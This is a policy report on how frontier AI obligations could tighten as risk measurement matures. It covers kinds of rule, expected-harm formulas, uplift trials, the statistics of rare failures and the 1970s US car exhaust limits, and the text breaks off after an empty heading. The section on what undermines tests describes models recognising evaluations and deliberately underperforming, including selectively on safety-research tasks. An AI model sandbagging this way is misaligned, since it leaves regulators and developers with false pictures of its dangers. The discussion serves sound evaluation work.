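# Designing frontier AI obligations that tighten as risk measurement matures

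## Three kinds of obligation and what a regulator must measure to use each

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies develop them. Governments have begun to place legal duties on these companies because a model that can help a biologist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer would bear only part of the harm. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents.

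Nobody can yet measure the risks of frontier AI well. Structural engineers can state what load a bridge will bear and how far wrong the figure might be, but nobody can do this for the chance that a particular model will contribute to a catastrophe. Waiting for better measurement leaves the public unprotected in the meantime, while detailed requirements written now may be the wrong ones. One option is an obligation that starts with what a regulator can check today and becomes stricter and more exact as measurement matures. Measurement matures as independent assessors increasingly arrive at the same estimate, know its margin of error, and find that events match it. Most of the evidence on how such obligations work comes from air pollution, nuclear plants, aircraft and banks, whose regulators all had to write rules for risks they could not yet measure well.

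### One duty written three ways

How much a regulator has to measure depends on the form of the duty. A prescriptive rule requires a firm to take specific actions. An outcome-based rule requires a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A process-based rule requires a firm to analyse its risks, plan controls and follow the plan. Legal scholars often call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts them by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. Process rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules to what the firm then does, and outcome rules to the results, including any harm to outsiders.

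Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could write the duty in any of the three forms, using broad or exact wording in each.

| Kind of rule | Broad wording | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Install suitable filters against biological misuse. | Run a filter on every request and answer that blocks listed topics in virology, and remove listed papers from the training data. |
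| Outcome-based | The model must not give material help to anyone making a biological weapon. | In a controlled trial, novices with the model may complete no more than a set percentage more of the laboratory steps than novices with only a search engine. |
| Process-based | Assess and manage the risk of biological misuse. | Before each release, run named tests, write down the result that would trigger extra safeguards, submit the plan to an outside reviewer, follow it, and revise it every six months. |

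An inspector would do different work under each rule. Under the prescriptive rule, the inspector confirms that the filter is running, without having to judge how well it works. Under the outcome rule, someone must measure how much the model actually helps an attacker, and any trial has to use stand-ins for both the attacker and the weapon. Under the process rule, the inspector reads the developer's analysis, judges whether it is sound, and then checks whether the developer did what it wrote down.

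### When each form works

Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of the three forms would work if a government could research, monitor and enforce at no cost. Since it can't, they argue, the choice depends mainly on two conditions. The first is how cheaply the government can assess the output it cares about, either directly or through a proxy that tracks it closely. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector on the chimney. The second is how alike the firms are, which depends on whether most of them operate in similar ways at a given moment and whether their technology stays fairly stable over time.

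Outcome rules work only if the regulator can assess what firms produce. Prescriptive rules work only if firms are similar enough, and stay similar for long enough, for one remedy to suit them all. The case for process rules is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms know more about their own hazards than the government does and the law can oblige them to use that knowledge. Even then, the government must understand the goal in general terms, though it cannot measure progress towards it.

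American meat inspection illustrates the reasoning. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where it could control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The department also set standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, but these were not enough on their own, because inspectors could test only a limited number of samples and meat sometimes had to ship before the laboratory results arrived. Regulators therefore combine the forms in practice, and Coglianese and Lazer present them as ideal types.

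Coglianese has since put more emphasis on how outcome rules depend on measurement. These rules are popular with economists and presidents because they let each firm find the cheapest way to comply. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, prompted by the carmaker's cheating on diesel emissions tests, he wrote that this kind of regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) specifies that outcome rules go wrong when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

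A badly defined standard can cause harm even without fraud. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed bags that passed. The bags protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese adds the example of child-resistant medicine bottles, which met their standard but frustrated adults, who left them open. Similarly, if a law counted only dangerous answers about pathogens, an AI developer could comply with a model that refused every question about infectious disease, even though that model would be useless to a hospital.

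Outcome rules are also hard to apply to catastrophes, which are too rare to count. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), an article reporting on a workshop of regulators and researchers, distinguishes performance that is measured, such as the smoke from a stack, from performance that is predicted with a model, such as the behaviour of a reactor in an accident. Prediction gives the firm a great deal of discretion. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own models and data favourably without quite lying. A regulator can respond by prescribing the modelling method in detail, but this removes much of the flexibility that made the outcome rule attractive.

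Prescription is still not a safe default. Participants at the same workshop said prescriptive rules could be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, because nobody may know how much safety the prescribed equipment delivers. They saw a better case for such rules where the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work well. The stakes are high for frontier AI, but existing safety technology is not known to work well.

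### Process rules for AI, and what they leave to check

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the framework to AI and prefer process rules. They argue that AI systems differ in design, training data and use, and keep changing, so neither fixed design standards nor uniform performance tests will fit them all. A regulator can still apply the ordinary brake test to an AI-assisted car brake, but a general-purpose model has no comparable single task. They would let regulators add prescriptive rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. Lawmakers were already leaning toward process rules by 2023, when *Regulatory Markets* described almost all AI regulation in the West as management-based.

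Variety is a weaker argument against prescriptive rules for frontier AI than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum consider everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, whereas a handful of frontier developers train broadly similar models in broadly similar ways. On Coglianese and Lazer's second condition, these firms look fairly alike at any one time but are not stable over time. That leaves room for prescriptive rules on whatever changes slowly, perhaps physical security or the contents of an incident report, even while tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities keep changing.

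Process rules also have their own measurement requirements, which Coglianese and Lazer work out with a simple model of a firm's incentives. Planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings a net payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only after planning; before that, it knows the expected value, E(M). The government can set an expected penalty P₁ for failing to plan and another, P₂, for planning but not following through.

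- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, P₁ is enough. Once forced to look, the firm acts on what it finds out of self-interest.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then needs P₂ to make it act.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the regulator needs both penalties. Coglianese and Lazer think this is likely the most common case.

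A requirement to act on findings can also discourage a firm from looking for them. In their example, planning has a 10% chance of turning up something worth $1 million to the firm, so the expected value of planning to the firm, E(M), is $100,000, and the firm will spend up to that amount on it. Now add a 10% chance that planning turns up a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. An AI developer that must install expensive safeguards whenever its own tests reveal a dangerous capability has the same incentive to test lightly, unless the law also compels the tests and lets outsiders see how the developer ran them.

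The regulator therefore needs access to the firm's data, enough skill to judge whether the plan follows from the data, and a way to check whether the firm carried out the plan. Skill may be the hardest to get. The Department of Agriculture had an inspector in every meat plant, yet government auditors reported in 2002 that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to evaluate the plants' plans.

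Without such checks, firms tend to produce the paperwork and little else. Coglianese and Crum concede that companies may "go through the motions" and conclude that process rules need audits and that the law should specify what auditors may see. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, also warns of "symbolic compliance". It recommends that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, rather than fill in rigid templates. That remedy also depends on someone who can tell a good justification from a bad one.

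### Broad principles or specific rules

Choosing how specific to make a duty is separate from choosing which of the three forms it should take. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", from rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Rules give firms certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and can cover cases nobody foresaw, but they lead to more argument over what counts as compliance.

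Some scholars treat "outcome-based" and "management-based" as near-synonyms for "principle-based", since all three are less specific than rules. The terms overlap only partly, because every form of duty has a broad and an exact version, as the table above shows. Coglianese and Nash give a railway example in which both versions set an outcome. The broad version requires that plants beside the track do "not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and the exact version requires that they stay at least three feet away.

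For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles rather than detailed rules. Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and change fast, and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule written today would probably require the wrong things. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives diverge from the public interest, so they need close oversight. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write one. Frontier developers also have enough money to cope with some legal uncertainty.

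They therefore propose three initial steps: require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level; have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers do so; and urgently build up regulatory expertise. Oversight could include a safety case before deployment (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough) and perhaps officials stationed in developers' offices. As best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, the regime should become more rule-based, one duty at a time. They reviewed nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper and would keep most of them broad for now, but they think a regulator could already specify which categories of information developers must report.

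The plan depends heavily on regulators being able to judge whether developers comply with a principle before they can write specific rules. Schuett and colleagues say that regulators have, or soon will have, some of the necessary expertise and can borrow the rest from independent specialists. The example of the meat inspectors is a reason for caution about this claim. If expertise arrives late, a principle such as "acceptable risk" will in practice mean whatever the developer decides it means during the years when the risks are least understood. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that divergent incentives are a reason both to distrust companies with open-ended principles and to expect them to game specific rules.

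Nothing in the recommendation forces the later move to rules either. It names the conditions, better practice and more capacity, but sets no date, provides no test for when they hold, and gives no body a duty to check. A developer comfortable with broad principles could argue every year that practice is still too immature. The paper points out that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles, though its first regulators knew more than the industry did, and AI regulators do not. The paper accepts that a regime with more rules might be better from the start if any of the seven assumptions fails.

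How easily a requirement can be changed depends on whether it is in a statute, a regulation or a technical standard. Statutes are usually the slowest to amend, so Schuett and colleagues generally expect regulations to be more specific than statutes, and technical standards more specific than regulations. Standards bodies can be slow too, particularly when they need consensus among many members, and companies may dominate them.

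### Two meanings of "tighten"

A duty can tighten by becoming stricter, so that the law tolerates less harm, or by becoming more exact, so that it leaves less to interpretation. People often confuse the two, but one can increase while the other decreases. A rule requiring three feet of clear ground beside a railway is more exact than "not a fire hazard", but it may protect less in a dry summer. Similarly, if a legislature replaced "no material help" to a weapon-maker with a numerical limit on trial results, the duty would be more exact, but whether it was stricter would depend on the number.

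Better measurement most directly affects how exact an obligation can be. Once assessors can agree on how much a model helps a novice, the law can state a figure and an inspector can enforce it. Strictness can change for other reasons. Coglianese and Nash distinguish limits based on an acceptable level of risk from limits based on what known technology can achieve. A technology-based limit can become stricter when someone builds a better filter, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

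Better measurement can also justify a looser limit. Suppose a legislature will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some harm, and assessors' estimates might be ten times too low. A cautious regulator would then leave a safety margin and approve only models with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 or less. If better methods cut the possible error to a factor of two, the regulator could approve models with an estimated risk of up to 1 in 20,000 without reducing public protection. New evidence may also show that a feared risk was always small, so the burden of safeguards designed for a larger risk outweighs their benefit.

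This matters for the design of a ratchet, a provision that makes a duty stricter over time and hard to loosen. In the example, a ratchet on the tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 would maintain the level of protection while letting the margin shrink as knowledge improves, whereas a ratchet on the approval figure would lock in the margin after it was no longer needed.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) goes further and argues against permanent ratchets altogether. It borrows the idea of buffers that build up in booms from bank regulation, and proposes AI requirements that tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows, partly on the ground that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. That political argument may be right, but slower progress does not make the models already in use safer or improve anyone's understanding of their risks.

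## How well the risks of frontier AI can be measured now

Developers and governments mostly measure what a model can do. They give it a virology exam or a simulated company network to break into, and record a score. A legislature that wants to limit harm also needs to know how much a model with that score helps malicious users beyond what they could do without it (researchers call this uplift), how many people will try to cause harm, how often they will succeed, and how much damage each success will do. Quantitative risk analysis estimates each of these as a number, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

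### From a test score to expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as a product:

E[H] = N × P × h

The expected annual harm from one kind of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all kinds of attack. A model can raise any of the three terms by drawing in new attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more destructive. The test score affects the estimate only through a judgement about how much the model changes these terms.

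If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, P is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success in the steps before it. If any one of several routes would be enough, P is the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, an attacker with a 30 percent chance of getting into a network by phishing and a 20 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw has a 44 percent chance overall, if they try both and the two are independent.

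### A worked example from cybercrime

The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides that sum among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large firms, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and a loss of $4 million per successful attack, for a total of $100 billion.

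It then supposes that anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, over the internet. AI adds 10 percent more attempts, by assumption. The success rate comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six runs out of ten. The added harm is then:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

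The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion. It is proportional to the baseline, so it would be $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues describe most of the inputs as their own starting assumptions and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. Only the success rate of 0.60 comes from testing the model. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the total would still be about $49.9 billion, because almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion estimate comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime. The number of extra attempts and the success rates for these crimes are both guesses, so a better network test would hardly improve the estimate.

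Even the 0.60 success rate is doubtful. The paper also estimates it by multiplying the chances of passing each phase of an attack, using values from an earlier model of ransomware against smaller firms, and gets 0.084. The paper does not resolve this sevenfold discrepancy. Using 0.084 would reduce the $12 billion figure to $1.7 billion.

The calculation counts only the extra attempts. If the existing 50,000 attempts also began to succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 50, they would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added high-volume crime, the total would drop to about $43 billion.

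The paper's firmest claim is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, whichever baseline is used. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's frontier AI law, which applies it to a single incident, not to a year of mostly small crimes. The claim holds under each uncertainty alone, but not under all of them together. With the lowest baseline, the success rate of 0.084 and complete defence against high-volume crime, the added harm is about $0.55 billion a year.

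The formula can also give a vague duty to restrict access a numerical target. To reduce $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer's identity checks, monitoring and other controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. Auditors would still have to find out whether any existing controls achieve that.

### Where the formula gives no number

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, but do not estimate the total risk: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Cybercrime analysts can correct their estimates against breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that analysts have nothing to check their estimates against. No existing biological test combines coverage of all six stages, room above current scores and acceptance beyond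 one company. The paper therefore describes what a biological threshold should look like, but says nobody can apply it yet.

That description sets the limit as a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success. Ratios can mislead when the starting chance is tiny. Suppose a novice has a 20 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all the physical work. Flawless planning advice from a model would raise the overall chance fivefold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. A rule that applies at a doubling would cover that model, but a rule that applies once the overall chance reaches 1 percent would not. The paper partly avoids the problem by counting only uplift at the stages that now hold attackers back, such as formulation and delivery. Laboratory automation and AI tools for designing biological molecules may weaken those barriers, so the estimates would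 need regular revision.

The paper drops expected harm as a measure for AI that automates AI research. Such automation has no precedent, so there is no record from which to trace how it causes damage. There are also many paths to damage, since faster progress would worsen many other risks at once. Defenders would have less time to respond to each new model, and researchers might understand the new models less well. The pace of progress, unlike the harm, can be calculated from published scores.

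The proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The pace of progress is the rise in a company's score on an index of many benchmarks, divided by the time between releases. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, which was 16 points above a model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a pace of about 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, well below the threshold.

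A regulator could check this sooner than it could check expected harm, but the result depends heavily on the trend line, which in this example is based on two older models. The threshold also measures past progress, since each jump in scores happens before the new model can help with research, and a company could lower its apparent pace by delaying a release. More computing power could produce the same acceleration without any automation, although the paper argues that faster progress would justify precautions whatever its cause. The figure of five has the weakest basis, because it comes from what the main companies have already accepted in their own policies rather than from evidence that four would be safe.

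### Capability thresholds and moving baselines

Companies' safety frameworks, in which they publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach uses capability as a proxy for risk and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Without such a link between a threshold and a concrete harm, it is hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. Two models with the same virology score could pose very different risks if one is open to the public and the other only to vetted laboratories.

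Many companies also judge marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines. Some compare the model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each of ten successive models adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model carries about 2.6 times the original risk.

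The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing rival. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Even a clear finding of no difference would not have shown how much either model helps compared with using no model. A law that limits marginal risk therefore has to name the baseline, and probably a date for it. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk does this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

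### What experts estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to model every step from a model's test scores to the resulting risk for nine kinds of cyberattack. They followed the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choose a scenario, break it into steps, estimate the risk without AI, pick tests that indicate a model's ability, estimate how each score changes each part of the risk estimate, and combine the results in a computer simulation.

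For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave their best guess for each term in the model, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. This was slow because the model needed up to 50 such estimates from each expert, and 34 of the 43 people the researchers approached did not take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

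On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded, so estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts were also less certain about more capable models, the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

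Some results may be artifacts of the method, such as the finding in two scenarios that current AI lowers the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so left out the most damaging outcomes. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They see the benefit in publishing each estimate, which lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

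The tests behind such a model can quickly become too easy to be useful. In late 2025 a leading AI model solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the study. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93 percent, too high to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A regulation that named Cybench would have needed amending within a year.

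### Trials with human participants

A randomised trial can measure uplift without relying on a benchmark. Researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. The result still depends on the choice of comparison and outcome, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that calling a trial an uplift study does not specify its design or the quantity it estimates.

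*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in a working laboratory, of whether AI models help novices with biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI models, and the rest could use both, including leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

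The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. By a standard calculation, a trial would need somewhat over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have a four in five chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

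The width of such intervals matters for how a law is worded. This trial's interval includes 2, so the trial cannot establish whether the model doubles a novice's chances. It would not trigger a law that requires extra safeguards only once doubling is proven, nor would it satisfy a law that requires the developer to prove that the model does not double those chances. The first kind of law rewards developers for running small trials, which rarely prove anything. The second gives them a reason to run large ones, but it may also hold back harmless models while trials are slow and expensive.

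Results differ in computer-based trials. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites the laboratory result alongside a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used eight sets of tasks and two small groups, of 10 and 47 people.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by doing it. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviews the participants' conversations with the models, reports that the models often gave wrong advice. It also reports that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice helped to hold the novices back, the result may not apply to newer models. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results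 appeared the following February, so even a well-run study may describe models that developers have already replaced.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run for Amazon. Its 527 participants, who had at most limited training in the relevant science, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for existing plans that participants revised with the model's help. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the limits.

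Setting the criteria beforehand stops a developer from picking a convenient definition once the results are in. However, requiring both comparisons to pass makes it more likely that a real danger goes unnoticed. For example, the model improved the operational side of revised chemical plans, but that was not enough to count. The expert scores are also predictions, since nobody can ethically carry out the plans to test them. P in the harm formula therefore remains a matter of judgement.

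Similar trials can track how fast models improve. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make an AI training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. Repeating this trial across many tasks would show how much AI speeds up AI research more directly than an index of benchmark scores does.

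### What undermines the tests

All these estimates depend on a model showing its full ability during a test. Recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability. In Anthropic's biological trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. The company judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the dip could reflect chance, a real decline, or a model performing below its ability because it recognised the trial.

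Evaluators can also fail to draw out what a model can do (weak elicitation). They may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. On the simulated company network, performance rose by up to 59 percent when evaluators raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. Using the same limit for every model makes their results comparable but doesn't show what an attacker with more money could do.

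A model might also underperform on some kinds of task without disclosing it, even when it does not detect a test. If it did so only on a certain kind of work, such as tasks presented as safety research, a single score would not reveal the gap. Evaluators could check for one by describing matched tasks in different ways and comparing the model's results. If a developer used such a model to help build its safety tests, the same behaviour could weaken those tests.

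A safety margin could allow for such errors, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for one. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. The size of the margin is hard to set while nobody knows how far a typical test understates a model's ability.

### Why clean tests cannot rule out rare disasters

Even if every test drew out a model's full ability, testing alone would reveal little about very rare failures. Suppose that a model fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and that an assessor runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

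(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no failures, an assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

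Current tests are much smaller than this. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the simulated network attack in all ten of its runs, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5 percent. But ten failures can only rule out a rate above about 26 percent, and it would take 59 to rule out one above 5 percent. A single lucky run could also trigger the lowest cyber threshold in their paper. The threshold is supposed to prevent this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero, but a single success always lifts it above zero.

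The trials also have to be representative of real use. Testing 30,000 rewordings of one question would provide much less evidence than testing 30,000 different attacks, and real attackers search for weak spots instead of sampling at random. A new version of the model may behave differently, in which case the trials have to start again. At scale, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests means 100 failures for every million such requests. If the limit is on disasters per year, each trial is a year of operation, so 30,000 trials would take 30,000 years.

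Engineers in other industries, including nuclear power, reduce the number of trials they need by testing the parts of a system separately. Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards. About 300 trials of each without a failure would put both failure rates below about 1 in 100, and multiplying these limits gives a combined limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials. This works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Assessors would therefore have to test the second safeguard on attacks that had already beaten the first.

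### Signs that measurement is maturing

Agreement between assessors is perhaps the most easily observed sign that risk measurement is maturing. A regulator could give two teams the same model, keep them from sharing results, and compare their estimates. No one has yet independently replicated the simulated network test, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in three of ten runs in one UK institute evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Trials that rely on expert scores could publish how often the experts disagree. Amazon's trial brought in another expert whenever two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood.

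Assessors who agree may still all be wrong, so their methods also need a known error rate. Researchers could train a model to hide an ability, mix it with ordinary models, and count how often assessors miss the hidden ability. Experts who estimate risks need similar checks. One would expect experts to report wider ranges when their guesses lie far from the group's average. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, this held strongly for some experts and hardly at all for others, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8.

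Assessors can test their risk estimates by making forecasts and comparing them with what happens. For ransomware, an assessor could publish an estimate of next year's attacks and losses, and of the share due to AI. Checking that estimate would require better data than analysts have now, because victims often don't disclose attacks and attackers rarely publicise their failures. Mandatory incident reports could help. For biological weapons, assessors can forecast the results of the next laboratory trial before it begins.

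A mature test should also be hard to game. Assessors can fix the computing budget, the number of runs and the passing score before testing starts, then use new questions that neither the developer nor the model has seen. If scores change sharply with the new questions, or when assessors remove clues that the model is being tested, the original result was unreliable. Cyber risk will probably meet these standards before biological risk does, because cyberattacks are common enough that forecasts can be checked within a year.

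## Car exhaust limits set before the technology existed

In the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, the U.S. Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in new cars' exhaust by 90 percent by the 1975 and 1976 model years. No carmaker had a proven way to do it. Such a rule is called technology-forcing because firms cannot meet it with the technology available when legislators adopt it. The rule was also outcome-based. Equitable Growth (2016) points out that carmakers could develop their own device or license someone else's.

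Congress had first tried a gentler approach, allowing the federal health department from 1965 to set exhaust limits only at levels that existing technology could reach. The technology improved slowly. The Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), the court opinion that later reviewed the 1975 limits. Even without a conspiracy, limits that follow existing technology give firms little reason to improve it, because a company that builds a better device gives the regulator grounds for a stricter limit.

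### Limits, penalties and a one-year delay

The law set the cuts as percentages and gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 180 days to convert them into grams per mile and specify how to measure emissions. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the baseline was the 1970 limit, so the limits fell from 4.1 and 34 grams per mile to 0.41 and 3.4. Nitrogen oxides had no federal limit yet, so the EPA had to measure uncontrolled 1971 cars and set the limit at a tenth of their average, about 0.4 grams per mile.

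The table's figures for uncontrolled cars and interim limits come from *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973), and its later dates come from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

| Pollutant (grams per mile) | Car without controls | Original limit and model year | National interim limit for 1975 | Model year when the original limit took effect |
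|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers for many 1981 and 1982 cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

A carmaker could not sell a model until the EPA had tested it and issued a certificate, and each car sold without one carried a penalty of up to $10,000. Emission controls had to work for five years or 50,000 miles. The EPA could also test cars as they left the factory and order a recall if a substantial number of well-maintained cars failed in use.

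From January 1972, a carmaker could ask for a one-year suspension of the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits. The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could grant the suspension only if it found that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the industry had made all good faith efforts, that the applicant had shown that effective technology would not be available in time, and that neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated otherwise. If it granted the suspension, the EPA had to set the strictest interim limits that available technology could meet at a reasonable cost. Any longer delay needed an act of Congress.

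### One passing car in 500

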